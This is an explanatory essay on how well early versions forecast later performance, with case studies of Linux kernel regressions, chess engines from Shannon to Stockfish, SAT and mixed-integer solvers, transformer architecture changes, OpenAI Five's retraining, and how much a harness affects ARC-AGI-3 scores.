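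Todd Little looked for that evidence in the records of Landmark Graphics, a software company in Houston. *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (2006) reported results that challenged the claim that uncertainty narrows as work proceeds. In a related talk, *The Uncertainty Surrounding the Cone of Uncertainty*, Little presented data from more than one hundred commercial software projects at a single company. One company's record can't establish how estimates behave everywhere, but it does cast doubt on the cone as a general rule.

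Part of the disagreement may come from whether people measure errors in the forecast of total time or of remaining time. If a team's remaining work always takes twice as long as it expects, then on a 12-month project it will forecast 6 months at the start. After 6 months it will expect to need 3 more, for a total of 9, and after 10 months it will forecast a total of 11. The forecasts approach the true figure, so a graph of them looks like one side of a cone. But they improve only because more of the total has already elapsed, and the team is no better at judging the remaining work than it was at the start.

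Forecasts also can't improve if nobody revises them. *Reducing estimation uncertainty with continuous assessment* (2010) says that developers usually do little to recalibrate an effort estimate once they have made it. The paper proposes monitoring a project's progress and recalculating the remaining effort with a cost model.

### Linux, release after release

Even a correct forecast of a program's speed may not hold for later versions. Linux is a good test because it still offers many system calls from early Unix, such as *fork*, *read* and *write*, and we can't tell how long these calls take from the fact that they have lasted.

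*An Analysis of Performance Evolution of Linux's Core Operations* (Ren, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2019) timed 13 kernel operations across seven years of releases, from version 3.0 to 4.20. These were the operations that took the most time in a range of common programs, including a database and a web browser. Every version ran on the same Intel server, so hardware improvements did not affect the comparison.

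Three quarters of the operations were slower at the end than at the beginning. Some, including sending and receiving messages, took about twice as long. The slowdown was uneven. The time to send and receive a message more than doubled in version 3.10, recovered in 3.11, and more than doubled again in 3.12. A forecaster who extended the trend from any two neighbouring releases could have been badly wrong in either direction. *Linux syscall performance regressions explained* (2019), a blog post on the results, reports that performance mostly improved up to version 4.0 and deteriorated from version 4.7 onwards.

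To find the causes, the researchers disabled the change that had the largest effect on an operation, then the next largest, until the slowest and fastest versions differed by no more than 10%. Eleven changes accounted for most of the major slowdowns. Some added security and others added features, such as support for containers, which isolate programs that share a machine. The rest were configuration changes, including mistakes. Course notes from Harvard suggest that one such mistake slowed versions 3.10 to 3.15. It made the kernel do unnecessary bookkeeping every time a program called on it, which added 400 to 600 nanoseconds per call.

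Two of the security changes protect against Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that researchers made public in 2018. No performance model of version 3.0, however accurate, could have included the slowdown from these patches. Other slowdowns came from poor engineering, and better testing could have prevented them. Ren and colleagues rewrote two of the security changes and removed most of the slowdown they caused without weakening the protection.

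Users can also recover much of the lost speed themselves. They can avoid eight of the eleven changes by reconfiguring the kernel, and disable the other three with simple patches. With all eleven disabled, Redis, a program for storing data in memory, ran up to 56% faster in benchmark tests, and the web servers Apache and Nginx ran up to 33% and 34% faster. But disabling the changes also removes the security or features that some of them provided.

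A slower kernel affects some programs more than others. In the researchers' tests, Redis spent 41% of its time in the kernel, compared with 3% for Spark, which processes large data sets. If every kernel operation took twice as long, Redis would need 41% more time and Spark only 3% more. The tests used only Intel processors and the default configuration of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Commercial suppliers tune the kernel much further. Red Hat and Suse normally spent 6 to 18 months optimising a new version before releasing it to business customers, according to a blog post with the same title as the study, *An analysis of performance evolution of Linux's core operations* (2019).

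## How far chess programs and solvers improved on their early designs

Linux slowed down partly because its developers kept adding functions to it. Chess programs have had the same task from the start, and so have solvers, which look for values that satisfy a set of formal conditions. Researchers can therefore run versions from different decades on the same problems and measure how much programs with the same basic design have improved.

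### Shannon's design for a chess program

Most chess programs descend from a design by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, started from the fact that a computer can't play perfectly by following every line of play to its end. He counted about 10¹²⁰ lines, so a machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. He proposed that the program look only a few moves ahead and give each position it reaches a score, for example

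*f* = 200Δ*K* + 9Δ*Q* + 5Δ*R* + 3(Δ*B* + Δ*N*) + Δ*P* − 0.5Δ*W* + 0.1Δ*M* + …

Here Δ means White's count minus Black's. *K*, *Q*, *R*, *B*, *N* and *P* stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. *W* stands for pawn weaknesses, of which Shannon counted three kinds, and *M* stands for legal moves.

The program then works backwards from the scores, assuming that each side makes its best move. This procedure is called *minimax*. Suppose White's first option allows three replies, which lead to scores of 1, 3 and 5. Black would choose the reply that leads to 1, so that option is worth 1. If the replies to White's second option lead to −7, 2 and 4, that option is worth −7, and White should prefer the first.

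*Alpha-beta search*, which appeared several years later, gives the same answer with less work. Once the program finds the −7, it can drop the second option without checking the other two replies, because Black can already hold White to less than 1. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) explains that this lets a program search about twice as deep if it examines good moves first, but saves nothing if it examines the worst moves first. According to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), each extra *ply* (one move by one side) multiplies the number of positions by about 38, or by about six with alpha-beta search.

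Shannon doubted that searching every move to a fixed depth would work well. Looking three moves ahead for each side would take over 16 minutes per move, even at a microsecond per position. The program might also stop halfway through an exchange of queens and count White as a queen ahead. He preferred a program that discards pointless moves early and follows captures and checks until the position is quiet. Later programmers also extended the search until the position was quiet, a technique called *quiescence search*. Hsu cites an early measurement in which it was worth as much as four extra plies. Searching four plies deeper can multiply the number of positions by up to a thousand, while quiescence search multiplies it by two to four, so adding it could help as much as using a computer a few hundred times faster.

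### Playing strength and search depth

Chess ratings use the Elo scale. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score, on average,

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 points therefore means a score of 76%.

Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured how a chess program's playing strength depends on its search depth in experiments published in 1982 and 1983. He had Belle, a special-purpose chess machine he had built with Joe Condon, play against copies of itself that searched to different depths. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reviews the results. In the first experiment, which covered depths of 3 to 8 plies, each extra ply added an average of 246 rating points, and the gain did not shrink with depth. In the second, which covered 4 to 9 plies, the average gain was 217 points, with a hint of smaller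 gains from 6 plies onwards.

Each pair of versions played only 20 games. A score of 15 out of 20 suggests a lead of about 190 rating points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40 to 480. Heinz judged that neither Belle's results nor similar experiments had established the gain per ply with any confidence. He therefore ran 14,650 games between versions of Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time.

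| Depths compared (plies) | Score of the deeper version | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 71% | 159 |
| 7 and 6 | 73% | 169 |
| 8 and 7 | 69% | 137 |
| 9 and 8 | 66% | 118 |
| 10 and 9 | 66% | 112 |
| 11 and 10 | 64% | 101 |
| 12 and 11 | 62% | 84 |

With this many games, Heinz could conclude with 95% confidence that the later plies added less playing strength than the earlier ones. Fritz and Belle were different programs, so their curves may have flattened at different depths. But a forecaster who extended Belle's results in a straight line would have assumed that its curve never flattened.

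### Forecasting the defeat of the world champion

Forecasting from such a curve requires the machine's current rating, the expected increase in speed and the number of rating points gained per ply. If each ply requires searching six times as many positions as the last, a machine that is *s* times faster can search ln *s*/ln 6 plies deeper. AI developers now make similar forecasts when they extend a power law fitted to small neural networks.

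Hsu and colleagues had built Deep Thought, which examined 750,000 positions a second and played at a rating of about 2600. They planned a successor at least 1,000 times faster. By the formula, that speedup would add 3.9 plies, or about 770 points at the then-usual rate of 200 points per ply. They forecast a gain of about 800 points, to a rating of 3400, which was 500 above world champion Garry Kasparov's record. They expected speed alone to make the machine a serious challenger, and thought that with other improvements it might win "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov replied that such a machine might beat most grandmasters, but not him or Karpov.

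The forecast depended heavily on how many rating points each extra ply added. If each had added 100 points, roughly what Heinz later found for Fritz at 10 or 11 plies, the same increase in speed would have put the machine only about 100 points above Kasparov.

The successor, IBM's Deep Blue, beat Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997, five years after the earliest date its designers had suggested. Much of the delay came from building the machine. The slides for Hsu's talk *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* date the first release of the new chip to 1995. The finished machine searched 200 million positions a second instead of the planned billion, and its ordinary search reached about 12 plies instead of 14 or 15. Thompson recalled in a 2005 interview that his rough calculations in the early 1980s had put world-class play at 12 or 13 plies, which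 is very close to the depth Deep Blue reached, though he was speaking after its win.

The curve seems to have predicted the machine's strength less accurately. At 200 million positions a second, the formula gives a rating of about 3200, some 300 points above Kasparov's record. A player with that advantage should score about five points in six games, but Deep Blue won the 1997 match only narrowly. Six games are weak evidence, but the first match, in 1996, also went worse than the curve would suggest. The score was level after four games, and Kasparov then won the last two by exploiting the machine's weaknesses. Self-play could not have revealed this problem, because a copy of Belle does not study its opponent and prepare for the next game. Hsu concluded that speed alone was apparently not enough. For the rematch, his team put chess knowledge ahead of speed, and between games it adjusted how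 much weight the machine gave to different features of a position. The 1997 result is therefore not a clean test of a forecast based on speed.

Still, some forecasts made without measurements were much worse. *ComputerChess History* mentions a 1958 prediction that machines would defeat all humans within ten years. In January 1988 Kasparov said no computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, but Deep Thought beat one ten months later. But such forecasts were sometimes right. *Chess and Informatics* records that David Levy, an International Master, bet $1,000 in 1968 that no computer would beat him by 1978, and won.

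### AlphaZero and the neural version of Stockfish

Chess programs in 1999 still followed Shannon's basic design, according to Hsu. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, changed both parts of that design, the scoring formula and the search. A neural network replaced the handwritten formula and estimates each position's likely result and which moves deserve attention. The search adds one position at a time to the tree, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that have done well so far, and averages the network's estimates instead of taking minimums and maximums. The network learns from games that the program plays against itself, as *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) explains.

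AlphaZero won a match against Stockfish, a leading program of the older type, but the conditions didn't suit Stockfish. According to the blog post *truth from zero* (2017), Stockfish had ample processing power but spent one minute on every move, whether obvious or critical. It played without its opening book or its tables of perfect endgame play, and had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already evaluated. It still drew almost three quarters of the games. Even if AlphaZero won all the others, it scored only about 64%, which corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points.

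Stockfish's developers then adopted half of the new design. They kept alpha-beta search, but since version 12, in 2020, the program has used a small neural network to score positions. The network has to be fast because the search runs it millions of times a second. One move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program updates its previous calculation instead of starting again. The developers removed the handwritten scoring formula altogether in Stockfish 16.1.

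Stockfish's developers report gains of up to 50 Elo points for version 16, 46 each for versions 17 and 18 and, by 2026, 44 for version 19. These are upper figures from games against the preceding version, so adding them up would probably overstate the progress against other opponents. The developers also say that a user who moved from version 14 to version 17 could analyse games at least six times faster at about the same quality, without a faster computer.

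Stockfish has stayed ahead of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero that it faced in most major finals around the time of Stockfish 16. But Stockfish's developers also trained version 18's networks on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated, and for version 19 they used a Leela network to rescore all the training positions. Someone who asked in 2017 which of the two designs would win would have missed the possibility of combining them.

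### What Shannon's design foretold

Shannon's design predicted the structure of later chess programs far better than their strength. Stockfish still searches a tree of moves and scores the positions at the ends of the branches, more than 75 years after his paper. But Shannon expected only "a fairly strong game" from an improved program, and readers could not have calculated from his paper how strong programs would become. Forecasting that required measurements from working machines, which came decades later.

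He was also only partly right about which version of his design would do best. He favoured selective search, and many early programmers tried to imitate human thought. In the 1970s, programs that examined almost every move became stronger than selective ones because faster computers let them search deeper. Selective search returned in the late 1980s, when Deep Thought's predecessor began to search further in lines where one side had only one good reply. Nobody knows how strong the programs that imitated human players could have become, because most developers stopped working on them.

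Shannon thought the chief weakness of his design was that the machine would not learn from its mistakes. He suggested a second program that would adjust the scoring formula based on game results, but considered the available methods impractical. Deep Thought's team automated the adjustment around 1990, using 900 games between masters to set about 120 parameters. The resulting formula was no better than the hand-tuned formulas of other academic programs, and worse than those of the top commercial ones. Handwritten scoring therefore looked better than learned scoring at the time, but Stockfish has since abandoned it for a neural network. The comparison is not exact, because Deep Thought learned only how to weight features that people had chosen, whereas a neural network can also learn which features matter.

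Shannon's design fell furthest short of his hopes outside chess. He thought a chess program might open the way to machines that translate languages, orchestrate melodies and make logical deductions. But *ComputerChess History* points out that minimax search with a handwritten formula did not transfer easily even to the board game Go. AlphaZero, by contrast, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with the same algorithm. Progress in chess was thus little help in predicting which other tasks the original design could handle.

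### SAT solvers and the time leap

In the early 1990s, the leading method for SAT solvers that can also prove a problem has no solution was *DPLL*, named after its four inventors. A DPLL solver guesses whether a variable is true or false, works out what follows, and goes back to try the alternative when it reaches a contradiction. *Conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL), which replaced DPLL as the leading method in the late 1990s, also records why each contradiction arose.

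Suppose one condition requires D to be true whenever A and C are both true, and another requires D to be false in the same case. A CDCL solver might proceed as follows:

1. It guesses that A is true, then B, then C.
2. It finds that D would have to be both true and false.
3. It traces the contradiction to A and C, and notices that B played no part.
4. It adds a new condition, that A and C are not both true.
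5. It returns to the point just after it guessed A, and sets C to false.

A DPLL solver would also give up C at this point. But after changing its guess about B, it could try A and C together again. If there were a hundred irrelevant guesses between A and C, it could repeat the mistake an enormous number of times.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared two decades of software progress with two decades of hardware progress. They ran old and new solvers on 200 problems, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem, using both a 1999 Pentium III computer and a 2019 server. They also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written to represent different periods, in a uniform style and without special programming tricks.

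| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Knuth's DPLL solver | 6 | 4 |
| Knuth's CDCL solver | 31 | 98 |
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The three new solvers solved an average of 94 problems on the old computer, while the three old solvers solved an average of 80 on the new one. Each group solved 124 problems in total, counting any problem that at least one of its members solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

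Newer hardware and software added more together than the sum of their separate gains, though, so the credit can't be divided in half. Old solvers on the old computer solved 53 problems on average. New hardware alone added 27, new software alone added 41, and the two together added 138. The newer solvers evidently make much better use of a fast machine, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that developers tuned some of them for modern hardware.

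Knuth's solvers help to separate the effect of the new basic idea from that of the refinements. With twenty years of hardware progress, his plain DPLL solver completed no more problems, while his CDCL solver completed three times as many. On the 2019 computer, the change from DPLL to CDCL raised the total from 4 to 98, and the modern solvers raised it to an average of 191. The second increase came partly from more careful programming and from refinements such as simplifying the problem first, restarting the search often and deleting learned conditions that no longer help. Simplifying each problem first also allowed DPLL to benefit from faster hardware. When Fichte and colleagues added this step, the DPLL solver's total on the new computer rose from 4 to 45.

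Tests on the old, slow computer did not reliably show which solver would do best on the fast 2019 one. The three newest solvers finished in the opposite order on the two machines, and siege went from last of the older three to first. Leaving out Knuth's programs, 10 of the 15 pairs of solvers kept their order, a decision accuracy of 67%. All nine pairs of a new solver and an old one kept their order, but only one of the six pairs from the same generation did. The reversal hardly matters for the newest three, which all solved nearly every problem on the 2019 computer. But a team that chose Grasp over siege because of the test on the old computer would have solved 17 fewer problems on the 2019 one. Fichte and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other sets of problems.

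### Mathematical programming solvers

Mathematical programming solvers find the best values for a set of quantities under given constraints, such as the cheapest way to supply shops from warehouses. In *linear programming* the costs and constraints are all linear. The problem becomes much harder if some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of warehouses to open. The usual method for these *mixed-integer* problems first solves the problem without the whole-number requirement, which gives a limit on how good any answer can be. It then splits the problem into cases and drops any case whose limit is worse than an answer already found. Alpha-beta search discards moves on much the same principle.

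*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a study by Koch and colleagues (2022) that compared solvers from about 2001 with solvers from 2020 on both kinds of problem. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites that study and a later one for a total speedup of between a thousandfold and a millionfold on mixed-integer problems since the early 2000s. Hardware and algorithms both contributed, and no single technique explains the gains.

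Other estimates isolate the software. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a machine-independent speedup of 780,000 times between 1991 and 2015, or a doubling every 15 months. It attributes the gain to advances that include better preparation of the problem, better methods for finding good answers early, and better *cutting planes*, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. Developers added these advances to the method of splitting and discarding cases without having to replace it, though it is debatable whether each is a refinement or a new idea. In SAT solving, by contrast, Knuth's programs suggest that faster hardware did little for the basic method until CDCL changed it.

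Theory did not reliably predict which method would be fast in practice. The ellipsoid method for linear programming is guaranteed not to have a running time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. But according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), nobody has produced a version that performs satisfactorily. Researchers got astonishing results with the dual simplex method instead, even though it lacks that guarantee.

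*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) discusses a 21-year record of the speed of two commercial solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, on fixed hardware. Gurobi's chief executive designed the benchmark and did the analysis, and had a commercial incentive to show large gains. But the benchmark cut off runs that took too long, which made the older solvers look faster than they were and so understated the progress. The improvement looks steady partly because the record combines many problems of varying difficulty. A company with just one of those problems might have seen no benefit from several releases, and then found that the next one solved it in minutes.

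## How much AI systems change between first design and release

The developers of chess programs and solvers worked on the same problems for decades. Language-model developers change the network, its training and the software around it every few months, and they also change what they want the model to do. Any of these changes can make an early measurement out of date.

### What remains of the 2017 transformer

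A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main steps. In the attention step, the network computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. Token *i* then receives a weighted average of the values of the tokens it can draw on, where the weight of token *j* is proportional to

exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*).

Here *q*ᵢ is the query of token *i*, *k*ⱼ is the key of token *j*, and *d* is the length of each. If one token's score inside the brackets is 2 higher than another's, it gets about 7.4 times the weight. Several of these calculations, called heads, run side by side. The feed-forward step then processes each token separately. *Technical Deep Dive* gives the original formula:

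FFN(*x*) = max(0, *xW*₁ + *b*₁)*W*₂ + *b*₂

The *W*s and *b*s are parameters. A *residual connection* adds each step's result to the token's existing values, and a normalisation step keeps the numbers in a steady range.

Recent models still use all of these steps. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka, 2025) compares GPT-2 (2019) with DeepSeek V3 (2024) and Llama 4 (2025) and notes how similar their structures still are. The components within these steps have changed much more.

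| Part | 2017 transformer | Common choices in 2025 and 2026 | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | After each step | Before each step, after it, or both, with a simpler formula | Steadier training |
| Position encoding | A signal added to each token | Rotation of queries and keys, or none in some layers | Longer texts |
| Activation | max(0, *x*) | SwiGLU, which multiplies two signals | Efficiency |
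| Attention | Separate keys and values for every head | Shared or compressed keys and values | Less memory |
| Feed-forward step | One network for all tokens | Many "experts", with a few active per token | More parameters at little extra cost |
| Mix of layers | Full attention in every layer | Full attention in a minority of layers | Cheaper long texts |

Normalisation came after each step in the 2017 design, but before each step in GPT-2 and most of its successors. In 2020, Xiong and colleagues found that the earlier placement made the start of training more stable. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI moved normalisation back to after each step in its OLMo 2 model, though not to exactly the 2017 position, and Google's Gemma 3 has it in both places. The OLMo 2 team reported steadier training, but its published comparison also included an extra normalisation of queries and keys, so the effect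 of the move alone is unknown from that comparison.

Without position encoding, attention ignores the order of the tokens. Most models now rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has no position encoding and relies on other layers to track order.

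Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the effect of several of these refinements. They varied one component of a small transformer at a time and compared the compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes had a compute-equivalent gain below 2. The full set of changes, including the earlier move from recurrent networks to transformers, gave a gain of 7.9, but multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7. A forecaster who multiplied the results of separate experiments would have overestimated the combined gain almost threefold. The largest transformer in their scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than DeepSeek V3, and they did not test mixtures of experts.

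### Making long texts cheaper

Most of the recent changes reduce the computing resources a model needs. While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. *Grouped-query attention* stores less by having several query heads share one set of keys and values. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of models whose parameters anyone can download, lists a coding model from October 2026 that has 56 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values in each of its 52 layers. The model stores 208 KiB per token, or 104 GiB at its maximum length of 524,288 tokens. With separate keys and values for every head, it would need 728 GiB.

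Developers disagree about how much this sharing reduces quality. According to Raschka, tests by the method's inventors and by the Llama 2 team found performance comparable to that of the original attention, while DeepSeek's tests found it worse. DeepSeek instead compresses the keys and values before storing them and expands them when they are used. This method performed slightly better than the original attention in DeepSeek's own tests.

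A *mixture of experts* replaces each feed-forward network with many, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because 9 of the more than 250 experts in each such layer are active. This lets the model store more knowledge without much more computation per token.

Developers have also limited how much of the preceding text some layers of a model can use. In Gemma 2, every other layer covered only the most recent 4,096 tokens. In Gemma 3, the window is 1,024 tokens, and there are five limited layers for every layer that covers the full context. Google found little effect on quality in its tests. The French company Mistral seems to have dropped such limits, which its earlier models had.

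*Hybrid* models go further and replace ordinary attention in most layers. Kimi K3 uses a mechanism called Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer explains that each head in these layers keeps a fixed-size table of 128 by 128 numbers instead of a list that grows with every token. The table holds as many numbers as the ordinary keys and values of 64 tokens would for one head of the same width. The other 24 layers still keep growing lists, which take up 27 GiB in total at a million tokens. If all 93 layers kept such lists, they would take up about 105 GiB.

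Raschka's gallery gives a rough idea of how far these changes have spread. It lists 31 models dated between 26 August and 23 November 2026, some of which are variants of one another. All 31 still have layers that match queries with keys, and 26 have mixtures of experts. Eight replace ordinary attention in most of the layers where it would normally appear. Only two use ordinary attention over the whole text in every layer. Three run some of their layers more than once. One of these, GLM-5.4, has 78 layers and repeats 28 of them, so each token goes through 106 steps.

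A forecaster in 2017 would have been right to expect attention to last, but wrong to expect it in every layer. The reason for the change would also have been hard to foresee. Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* connects the recent interest in processing long texts efficiently to reasoning models and agents, which keep many more tokens in context. A comparison of designs on short passages would not have measured efficiency on long texts, which developers now work hardest to improve.

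As with Unix and Shannon's chess design, a lasting structure is a poor predictor of capability. GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3 have similar structures, but GPT-2 could not do most of what people now ask of a language model. Raschka points out that working out which ingredients make a model good is notoriously hard, because developers also vary the data, training techniques and hyperparameters, and often do not document them.

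### From Kimi Linear to Kimi K3

Moonshot's models are a rare case in which the small early version of a large design is public. In 2025 the company published Kimi Linear, a hybrid with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. The company compared the design with full attention and with another hybrid, using the same training recipes on 1.4 to 5.7 trillion tokens, according to the blogger jianyuh (2025). In small artificial tests of memory, such as repeating a sequence backwards, Kimi Linear's new mechanism made no errors up to 2,048 tokens, while Mamba2, a well-known alternative, failed.

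Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes K3 as essentially a production version of Kimi Linear, scaled up 58-fold to 2.8 trillion parameters. He counts only one new component, which compresses the input to the experts. The small design thus predicted the structure of the large one very well. But K3 was also the successor to Kimi K2, Moonshot's 2025 flagship, and according to hfviewer, a site that tracks model architectures, K3 is not a scaled-up K2. Anyone who had extrapolated from K2 would have started from the wrong model. Moonshot claims that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of scaling as K2 did, but that figure reflects more than the architecture.

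Moonshot also changed the network after releasing K3. In November 2026 it released K3.1 Pro, which it made by training K3 further. K3.1 Pro kept the 69 layers with the new mechanism, but in the other 24, each token now attends to at most 2,048 selected positions instead of the whole text. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that the architecture is settled once pretraining ends.

### OpenAI Five and its second run

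OpenAI repeatedly changed the network behind OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, by playing against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single training run that began in June 2018 and lasted ten months. During that time the team learned from its experiments, added parts of the game it had first left out, and had to keep up with new versions of Dota 2. Restarting after every change would have taken too long, so the team altered the partly trained network and continued training, a procedure it called *surgery*.

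Surgery was meant to change the network without losing any skill. Suppose two units in one layer have the values 3 and 5, and a unit in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 1 and adds the results to get 11. The team could add a third unit with any value, say 7, and multiply it by 0. The sum would still be 11, so the network would play exactly as before, but further training could change the 0 to a more useful number. For other changes, such as adding a new game item, the team could match the network's earlier play only approximately.

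The team performed more than twenty surgeries, and many other attempts failed. The largest surgery, in August 2018, doubled the size of the network's main memory component and raised the number of parameters from about 44 million to 157 million. Most of the others gave the network more information or more actions to choose from. But the network kept the same basic type of memory throughout, and the team made only minor adjustments to the reward scheme it had designed at the start from its own knowledge of the game.

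OpenAI Five's early results were a poor guide to its later performance. In August 2018 it lost both its games at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against members of the public. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that their chart of its progress makes the early versions look weaker than they were, because the team rated them in the final version of the game, on which those versions had not trained.

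After the match, the team trained a new agent from scratch with the final network, settings and game. They called it Rerun.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Training compute (petaFLOP/s-days) | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | about 6.7 × 10²² | about 1.3 × 10²² |
| Surgeries | more than 20 | none |
| Result between them | won under 2% | won over 98% |

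Rerun used a fifth of the compute and won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, which is equivalent to a lead of more than 670 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Rerun was still improving when the team stopped training it. OpenAI Five had levelled off because of the limits of that particular run, but an observer could easily have mistaken the plateau for the limit of the design.

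Berner and colleagues did not establish what held the first run back, but they describe some likely causes. The network still had 128 parameters from an abandoned experiment, because surgery made it hard to remove anything. When a team member set them to zero, the altered network won about 55% of games against the unaltered one. The team also changed the learning rate by hand, sometimes in a hurry before a tournament.

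Starting over also caused a problem with one item, the Divine Rapier, which its owner drops on death and an opponent can pick up. It had caused no trouble in the first run, where the team added it late, but in Rerun it was available from the start, and agents that began to use it got worse. The same final design could therefore perform better or worse depending on the order in which the agent encountered parts of the game.

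These are only two runs, and a win rate between two agents trained in much the same way does not show how much better Rerun would have been against people. OpenAI could also train Rerun with less compute only because it had learned what to build from the first run, so the compute for both runs should be counted. Even so, a gap this large means that a design can perform far below its potential in its first full run, especially if developers were still changing it during training.

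### Training after pretraining

Developers usually train a language model further between pretraining and release. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture, the next month. Reasoning training usually has the model write several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. It then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

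This later training can add very few parameters to a model. In *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, Raschka (2026) singles out BTL-3, a model for coding agents, for its strong benchmark results. BTL-3 is an adapter for an existing model, Qwen3.6-27B. An adapter leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a correction to them. If a layer has a table of 5,000 by 5,000 parameters, a correction of the kind used in BTL-3 is the product of two smaller tables, 5,000 by 32 and 32 by 5,000. Together these contain 320,000 parameters, or 1.3% of the original 25 million.

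Training after pretraining can also be very large. Moonshot trained K3 to act as an agent in 51 million sandboxes, which are small, isolated virtual machines where a model can safely run programs. codepointer argues that K3's more efficient attention and faster code freed the computation for this training. If so, the architecture contributed to K3's capability partly by leaving more computation for a later stage, and comparing loss after pretraining would not measure that contribution.

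In 2023, Davidson and colleagues also estimated the gains from methods other than the tools and instruction training described earlier. These methods mostly use more computation for each answer.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | above 26 on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark | 5 to 50 times |
| A prompt to reason step by step | above 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
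| A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | above 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
| An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | above 10 on a coding benchmark | about 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, above 67 in mathematics | no change |
| The same, plus a vote among many answers | above 6 in science, above 2,000 in mathematics | above 16 in science, above 64 in mathematics |

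The gains in the last two rows depend heavily on the task, as InstructGPT's did. Many of these methods also work only once a model is large enough, which is the biggest problem for someone forecasting from an early, small version. Step-by-step prompting, for example, typically helps bigger models more, so a developer who tried it on a small prototype might have seen no benefit and left it out of the forecast for the full-size model. Davidson and colleagues did not know how the gains would change with further scaling, or how large the combined gain from all the methods could be.

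The figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from models that wrote out their reasoning only when asked. Developers now train models to do this without being asked. A forecaster who applied a further ninefold gain for step-by-step prompting to the score of a 2026 reasoning model would probably be counting much of the same improvement twice.

### One model with two scores

The software around a model can matter as much as its training. The clearest recent measurement comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules and goal players must discover by trying things. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for OpenAI's flagship model in two *harnesses*, the programs that pass the game's state to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

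The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the context window. ARC Prize also varied the *reasoning effort*, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

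| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. With both at maximum effort, the harness accounts for a 35.9-point difference. As a forecast of the other score, the Standard score would have been 36% too low at maximum effort and 82% too low at low effort, even though the model's parameters were the same.

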